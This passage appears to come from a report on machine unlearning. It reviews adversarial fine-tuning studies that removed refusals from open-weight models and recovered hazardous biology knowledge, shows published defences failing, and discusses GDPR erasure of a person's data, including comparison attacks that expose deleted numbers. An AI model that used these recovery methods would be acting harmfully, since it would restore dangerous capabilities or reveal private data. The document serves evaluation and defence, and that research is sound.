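Few developers report attacking their own open models before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published results of pre-release adversarial fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify the model.

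In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who is technically skilled, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. They then trained one version on biology with a web browser and another on hacking exercises.

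OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. It also scored below o3 on hacking, where the extra training made little difference. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned model didn't reach the High level.

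Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open models, since a release adds little danger if people can already download something equally capable. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. They acknowledge that judging releases this way can let small advances by different developers add up to a dangerous model without any single release looking important.

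The study gave its attacker the right access and a generous budget, but it measured what the model could do rather than whether removing knowledge had worked. OpenAI had filtered some hazardous text out of the training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut had no clear effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the cut. To test the filtering, Wallace and colleagues would also have had to train gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed, which they did not do but say might have made the model more capable.

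TamperBench, the system for tuning attacks to each model, also doesn't cover removed knowledge. Its published experiments measured whether models kept refusing harmful requests. For each pairing of model and attack, Hossain's team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can seem to succeed while ruining the model. One version of Qwen3 fell from 59% to 18% on the general test when the team chose settings only for harmful replies.

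On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, all 21 models scored at least 0.74 under their worst attack. The team also applied seven published defences to three of these models, and none of the defences withstood the full-strength attacks. Some did better against a weaker attack, which was limited to 64 training steps and used data with only 2% harmful examples. Once tuned, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no model with a tuned defence scored below 0.82. A company that sells fine-tuning could try to limit its customers to something like the weaker attack, but the publisher of a model's weights can't limit users in this way.

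Much of this method would also work for testing knowledge removal, including the search over settings and the limit on damage, but the score would have to check whether answers are correct. The current score is higher for replies that are compliant, specific and convincing, so a model that confidently invents a laboratory procedure could score well.

### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

All the removal methods covered so far start from a model that has already learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to prevent the learning by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The stricter of their two filters dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. This resembles exact unlearning with a whole subject as the forget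 set, except that a filter can miss relevant documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities.

They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models protected after training by circuit breaking, the technique behind the RR model. Che and colleagues needed only 16 steps to recover much of the knowledge from every unlearned model that was still useful. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology. This would be expected if the filtered models had never learned the material, since there would be no hidden knowledge to restore.

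Filtering the training data, however carefully, doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models used it about as readily as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but combining fine-tuning with passages in the prompt defeated every defence they tried. The evidence is also limited to small models and factual questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology test, so O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

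Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute that missing knowledge explains the resistance. They fine-tuned two of the published models, one filtered and one not, on WMDP's biology questions. The unfiltered model learned faster. But learning speed also depends on how a model's weights represent what it computes, and the weights can change without changing any of its answers. After such a change, the filtered model got 69.3% of the training questions right, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance was an artifact of how the weights happened to represent the model.

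The results don't fully support that conclusion. On questions held out of training, the filtered model still trailed, 54% to 60%, although the gap may be due to chance because each model had only three runs. The attack also lasted only 293 steps, so it is weak evidence of what happens over 10,000.

Their more general point is sound, though: a model can know nothing about a subject and still learn it very quickly. Take a model that multiplies its input by a single number $a$, and suppose the right answer always equals the input, which is either 1 or −1. With $a = 0$ the model outputs 0 every time and reveals nothing about the answer. Its error is

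$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2,$$

which has slope −1 at $a = 0$. One training step of size 1 therefore moves $a$ to 1, and every answer is then right. Proof that a model lacks some knowledge doesn't establish how hard it would be to teach, so a tester has to measure that separately.

### The objection that no model can pass

As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, an attacker who can fine-tune a model for long enough on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can hope for is to make the work onerous. Feng and colleagues object that fine-tuning may teach a model the knowledge it seems to recover. For both reasons, a pass or fail result is of little use here. A developer can more usefully report how much data, computing and skill recovery takes, and how that compares with learning the material some other way.

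Let $C_r$ be the cost of recovering the knowledge from the released model, $C_o$ the cost of getting it from the original, and $C_e$ the cost of getting it elsewhere, for instance from textbooks or another open model. If attackers take the cheapest route, publishing the unlearned model instead of the original raises their cost by

$$\Delta = \min(C_r, C_e) - \min(C_o, C_e).$$

Suppose the original model answers for free, recovering the removed knowledge costs \$20,000, and learning it over a few months from textbooks and a tutor costs \$5,000. Removal then makes the knowledge only \$5,000 more expensive, because the attacker can take the cheaper route. If an earlier release or a base model still holds the knowledge, the cost of getting it elsewhere, $C_e$, is close to zero, and so is the added cost, $\Delta$, however large the recovery cost, $C_r$.

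Measurements of the effort an attack requires tend to be too high, because the tester may have missed an easier attack. The effort also varies enormously with the target. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training data and, throughout training, periodically applied gradient ascent to some of the removed documents. Then they fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. The table shows how many millions of tokens of text this fine-tuning took.

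| Protection | 113 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering out single tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering, with gradient ascent during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

With the larger model, an attacker needed about twenty times as many tokens to teach it the subject after suppression during training, but only half again as many after RMU was applied to the trained model. Suppression can therefore make a subject harder to learn than leaving it out would. But two million tokens, the amount the attacker needed, is only about twenty books, and on medical questions suppression's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

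In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), recovery took 13 million tokens after RMU and 92 million after strict filtering, hundreds of times as many as for the filtered models in the table. The studies differ in their models, data and training settings, so the ratios within each study are more informative than the total token counts.

Even a ratio can mislead if it measures work an attacker doesn't have to do. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports that filtering out single tokens slowed the learning of medicine 7,000-fold, meaning that a model trained from scratch on the filtered data was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. But an attacker can fine-tune the filtered model instead of training one from scratch. Fine-tuning it back to normal took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, and only 1.5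 times as many when whole documents had been filtered out instead.

### What a statement of cost could look like

Computing is rarely the main expense. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or around \$100 at \$3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a large amount of fine-tuning, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They think good training data may be the bigger obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than \$200,000 to produce. But that sum also covered writing the test, so an attacker may need to spend much less.

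A developer who had removed hazardous biology from a model might publish a statement like this one, in which all the numbers are invented:

> The cheapest successful attack raised the released model's score on 500 unpublished biology questions from 30% to 60%, matching the original model's score. It used \$200 of computing and 80 million tokens of research papers, which two biologists took four weeks to select. A similar model that had never been trained on such papers needed 90 million tokens to reach 60%. The best open model from another developer scores 41% without fine-tuning. We did not test attackers who put research papers in the prompt.

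The \$200 is too little to deter an attacker, so the protection depends on the biologists' eight weeks of combined work. Teaching the subject to a model that had never learned it took only slightly more text, which suggests that little knowledge was left to recover. The 41% means that an attacker can restore part of the knowledge with a free download.

However, only the first attacker has to pay for fine-tuning. If that person uploads the fine-tuned model, everyone else can download it and get the knowledge. A developer should therefore compare the cost of recovery with what the most capable and determined attacker could spend, even if most people who want the knowledge could not afford to recover it themselves.

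## Which access level fits a legal request to delete personal data

A developer who has removed hazardous biology from a model can report how much effort an attacker would need to recover it. But if Ana Ruiz asks for her phone number to be deleted, European law may entitle her to that however hard the number would be to recover. The law doesn't specify an access level for checking compliance, so a tester has to derive one from the rules on what counts as personal data.

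### The right to erasure

The GDPR's *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* lets people demand that a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use their data, erase that data without undue delay. One of several grounds must apply, for example that the controller no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. If the provider took Ana's number from the web on the basis of a "legitimate interest" in training a model, she might first have to object to that use, and the provider could refuse if it had overriding reasons to continue. There are also exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims.

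Article 17 has no general exception for expensive erasure. It mentions cost and available technology only for a controller that has made the data public and must take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request.

The right covers only personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A training document containing Ana's name and number plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model's weights do. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages before the GDPR's articles, a person counts as identifiable if the controller or anyone else could work out who they are by means that are "reasonably likely to be used". Objective factors such as cost, time and technology determine which means are reasonably likely to be used.

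### An opinion about anonymity

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities, applied this test to AI models in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers four questions from the Irish authority about when a model trained on personal data is anonymous, how a developer can rely on legitimate interest to train a model and then to deploy it, and what follows if the training was unlawful. The opinion sets no test for whether a provider has erased one person's data from a model.

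According to the EDPB, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the developer never meant the model to reproduce it. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the chance of somebody extracting personal data directly from the model and the chance of somebody obtaining it through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both insignificant. A model designed to answer questions about particular people in its training data can't be anonymous. If the provider can show that using the model involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that use.

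In judging which means are reasonably likely, the EDPB wants regulators to consider:

- the training data, the model and the training procedure, including how unusual a person's record is
- the context of release, including who has access and what legal safeguards apply
- any additional information that would help someone identify the person
- the cost and time needed to obtain that information
- the technology available now and how it is developing

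A regulator may demand more testing for a public model, which an unknown number of people can attack in unknown ways, than for an internal one that only employees can reach. Regulators should treat a test the model passes as evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered. Ideally, they should also check that the provider has documented its threat model, although the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) doesn't prescribe one.

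The EDPB mentions unlearning as one of the optional safeguards that can help a provider justify its use of personal data. Others include accepting erasure requests that meet none of the grounds in Article 17, and letting people report that a model has repeated their data, with enough detail for the provider to reproduce the leak. A regulator can also order a provider that trained a model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. None of these measures specifies how a provider should check that unlearning has worked.

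### From anonymity to erasure

Anyone who wants a test for erasure therefore has to argue for one. If the provider has erased Ana's number, the model should no longer contain that personal data. The EDPB's anonymity standard has to hold for every person in the training data, so a tester can apply it to Ana alone. The model might pass for her and still not be anonymous, because it contains other people's data.

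This step is open to challenge because the GDPR doesn't define erasure. Its definition of processing lists erasure and destruction as separate operations (as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the regulation), so erasure may not require the provider to remove every trace. Still, a provider that could easily recover the number from its model has hardly erased it.

The EDPB says that an assessment of anonymity should consider direct access to the model, so the test goes beyond text-only access. In its account, extraction includes deducing personal data from the model itself, with little or no use of the query interface. An attacker who reads hidden states or fine-tunes the weights has direct access, and a filter on the model's replies doesn't stop them.

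The controller's own means count too, and the provider has more access than any outsider. It has the unlearned weights and may also have the original model, the training documents and records of past conversations. But a provider that still has Ana's number in a training document does not need to attack the model to find it. Her request applies directly to that document, and to any copy of the original model from which the number can be recovered. Once the provider has dealt with all of these, it has only the unlearned weights. A tester would then assume the provider can attack the weights but cannot use the original model, as with an open-weight model whose original never left the developer.

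A user may have saved replies from the original model, and a customer may have its weights. Both would be additional information in the EDPB's sense, so the assessment must cover comparison attacks even if the provider has deleted its own copy of the original.

The phrase "reasonably likely" narrows the test again. The GDPR uses it to decide whether information can be linked to a person, and the EDPB also applies it to whether anyone can extract the information from the model. Only extraction matters in Ana's case, since an attacker who asks for her number by name already knows whose it is.

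### The strict and lenient readings

On a strict reading, the provider has erased the number only if an attacker with the weights can't recover it. The EDPB's insistence on direct access and its instruction to consider unintended disclosure of the model both support this reading. So does the ordinary meaning of erasure, since locking a file in a cabinet doesn't erase it. But approximate unlearning would often fail this test, because fine-tuning can bring back much of what a model learned in its original training. The provider might have to retrain a large model to remove one phone number. Regulators must consider whether their orders are proportionate, but Article 17 doesn't expressly make an individual's right to erasure depend on its cost.

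On a lenient reading, the test should cover only what people would actually do. Almost nobody who wants Ana's number will steal a commercial model's weights to get it. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft amendment to the GDPR from May 2026, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the risk of identification is insignificant in reality, because the law prohibits it or it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. On this reading, testers of a closed service should use the features that its users have.

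A rough calculation shows why the lenient reading is attractive for outsiders. For each kind of attacker $k$, multiply the chance that they get access, the chance that they then look for Ana's number, and the chance that they find it. The overall likelihood $L$ that somebody gets the number is at most

$$L \le \sum_k P(\text{access}_k)\,P(\text{attempt}_k \mid \text{access}_k)\,P(\text{success}_k \mid \text{attempt}_k).$$

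Suppose anyone can query the model, there is a 1% chance that somebody will try to get Ana's number that way, and an attempt succeeds 5% of the time. The risk from queries is then 5 in 10,000. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the weights leak, a 0.1% chance that somebody who has them looks for Ana's number, and an 80% chance that this person succeeds. The risk from a leak is then 8 in a million, about a sixtieth of the risk from queries. If the provider publishes the weights instead, access is certain. With a 1% chance of an attempt, as for queries, and the same 80% chance of success, the risk from weight access rises to 8 in 1,000, which is 16 times the risk from queries.

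These numbers are invented, and the EDPB doesn't say what probability would be insignificant. But its standard has to hold for every person, so a provider can't use the average chance that somebody will look for a person's data. If Ana has a stalker, an attempt is close to certain, and queries alone contribute about 5%.

The lenient reading is less convincing when applied to the provider itself. The factors in Recital 26 are cost, time and technology, which concern what someone can do more than what they want. The provider already has the weights, and a short round of fine-tuning costs very little. The lenient reading would still treat the provider as unlikely to try to recover Ana's number, because it has just agreed to delete it and presumably doesn't want it back. If good intentions were enough, the provider could keep almost any personal data and call it anonymous.

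The strict reading therefore fits the provider's claim that it has erased the number from the model. To test that claim, the provider should run a controlled fine-tuning attack on the unlearned weights, training on strangers' numbers that reveal nothing about Ana's. The lenient reading is a better guide to the risk from outsiders, and so to what the provider should do first if the attack recovers her number. Ana needs protection at once if people can still get the number by asking ordinary questions. If it comes out only after fine-tuning weights that nobody outside the company has, the provider has more time to find a better method, but it shouldn't tell her that the number is gone.

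### When the person already knows the answer

Ana is the data owner, one of the three attackers that Patil and colleagues describe. She knows her own number and objects if it appears anywhere in a list of $B$ candidates. The EDPB gives this standard some support because it counts "probabilistic" extraction. An attacker who has ten candidates, one of them right, doesn't know Ana's number for certain but has learned a great deal about it.

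The law doesn't set a value for $B$, and no single value would suit every kind of data. A provider could instead check whether the model ranks Ana's real number higher than expected by chance. The provider would make up 9,999 numbers with the same format and area code, add Ana's, and rank all 10,000 by the probability the unlearned model gives them. If the model had never learned her number, her number would be equally likely to appear anywhere in the ranking, so it would have a 0.1% chance of being in the top ten.

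The provider should also check the bottom ten, because some unlearning methods make the right answer conspicuously unlikely. Checking both ends doubles the chance of a false alarm to 0.2% per request. A poor ranking on one prompt proves little, so the provider would have to repeat the test with other wordings and after fine-tuning. The method also needs many plausible alternatives. There are only eight common blood types, so the provider would have to pool those results from many people.

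Ana can't run this test herself, since a chatbot's website shows her only text. If the number appears, she has good evidence to send the provider, but she learns little if it doesn't. A regulator is better placed because the GDPR lets it demand the information it needs from a provider and get access to the equipment. The provider must also be able to demonstrate compliance. The EDPB adds that a regulator can find a breach of this duty if it can't confirm that measures to make a model anonymous were effective.

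A false answer may not satisfy Ana either. The EDPB notes that people may be able to extract inaccurate as well as accurate personal data from a model. Training the model to give a plausible wrong phone number hides the real one, but it arguably creates new, inaccurate personal data about her. If the wrong number belongs to somebody else, that person will get calls meant for Ana.

### How a deletion can expose the person

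A provider that complies with Ana's request may make her number easier to find, because comparing the two models can single it out.

Article 19 of the GDPR can make this worse. It requires a controller that erases personal data to tell the recipients of that data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB notes that this duty may apply when one company trains a model and another deploys it. If the notice names Ana, a customer that has the old weights knows whom to look up. It would be safer to send all customers the new model and ask them to delete the old one, without saying whose data was erased, though a customer that has its own copy can ignore the request.

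Retiring the old version is the most direct protection, although it doesn't affect outputs and weights that users have already saved. The provider also has to decide what to do with its archive, because a copy kept for rollback or research may still contain the number.

**Batching deletions** protects people well in a published average, because comparing the averages from before and after reveals only the total for everyone who left. It protects them much less in a language model, because an attacker can ask about each person separately. Wu and colleagues removed 100 medical records together, and their comparison attack still worked. A large batch does make it harder to work out who asked for deletion and when, but the provider can't wait long to assemble one. The GDPR gives it a month to tell Ana what it has done, or up to three months if requests are complex or numerous, so it may need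 a filter in the meantime.

**Limiting logs** helps if the provider's own records leak. Old conversations may contain Ana's number, and stored token probabilities would give an attacker one half of a comparison. But the provider can't control its users' logs, and it needs some records of its own to notice that somebody has asked about Ana 5,000 times. It could keep counts of suspicious queries and delete the replies.

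A filter has a similar problem, because it has to store Ana's number in some form to block it. Hashing, which replaces the number with a scrambled code, offers little protection, since an attacker who gets the hash function and the code can try all ten million seven-digit numbers. If the filter uses a list of protected names, an attacker could also find out who made requests by checking which names trigger a refusal. The provider could avoid both problems by refusing to give out any private person's phone number. That is easy for phone numbers but harder for dates of birth or jobs, which users often have good reasons to ask about.

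Acting before training is safest. The EDPB suggests leaving a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it, so that people can object in time. If they do, no version of the model contains the number, so an attacker has no earlier version to compare with a later one. But few people know which datasets they are in. The EDPB also suggests training with techniques such as differential privacy, which could protect people who never hear about the dataset, though this usually reduces the model's performance somewhat.

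### The law in late 2026

The definition of personal data has been in dispute for a year. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data rules. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, information would not be personal for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. A later recipient's ability to identify the person would not by itself make the information personal for that organisation.

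This change would narrow the set of attackers from "the controller or another person" to the organisation in question. A provider with the weights would still have to consider what it could do with them, but a company that only uses the model through an API could ignore what others with the weights might do. The change would matter less for Ana's number, which is linked to her name, than for a medical record that identifies the patient only by a code.

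The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected to the revised definition. They wanted it to state what personal data is, instead of what it isn't, according to the IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. The member states' governments agreed on their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They kept the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the EDPB would advise on how to apply pseudonymisation and anonymisation, and that the European Parliament is due to settle its position in February. Negotiations can start only after that, so the old definition still applies as of December 2026.

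The same package could affect erasure from models more directly. It would allow developers to hold sensitive data, such as health records, that got into a model unintentionally. Under the May draft from the Council of the EU, a developer that found such data would have to erase it. If erasure was impossible or took manifestly disproportionate effort, for example because it meant re-engineering the model, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. It would also have to document its assessment and monitor whether the protection worked.

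The fallback resembles the lenient reading in allowing suppression where removal is too hard. But the draft treats suppression as a substitute for erasure, which implies that a filter alone doesn't erase anything. The fallback is also written as an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, not as a limit on Article 17. The October position has replaced this draft. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, an analysis of the proposals, points out that developers have little practical guidance for erasing sensitive data from a trained model.

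Another provision could make it harder to demand erasure at all. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that the governments' text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. People could then seldom demand erasure on the ground that their data was processed unlawfully, and would have to object individually. Rudl describes the text more cautiously, saying it allows training where a company has a legitimate interest and preserves the right to object.

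In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. It found that the models had memorised song lyrics, which users could obtain with simple prompts, and that holding the lyrics in the weights was itself a form of copying. The court reached this finding about the weights using evidence from text-only access. The case concerned copyright, so it doesn't settle what the GDPR requires.

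Since January 2025, California's privacy statute has recognised that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. This wording is closer to a test of what the system can be made to produce than to the EDPB's concern with direct extraction. The statute doesn't specify how hard a tester must try, or whether a system still counts as capable if a filter blocks the answer. Its right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request. If Ana lived in California and had typed her number into a chatbot, she could ask the provider to delete it, but she would have a much weaker claim if the provider had copied it from a website.
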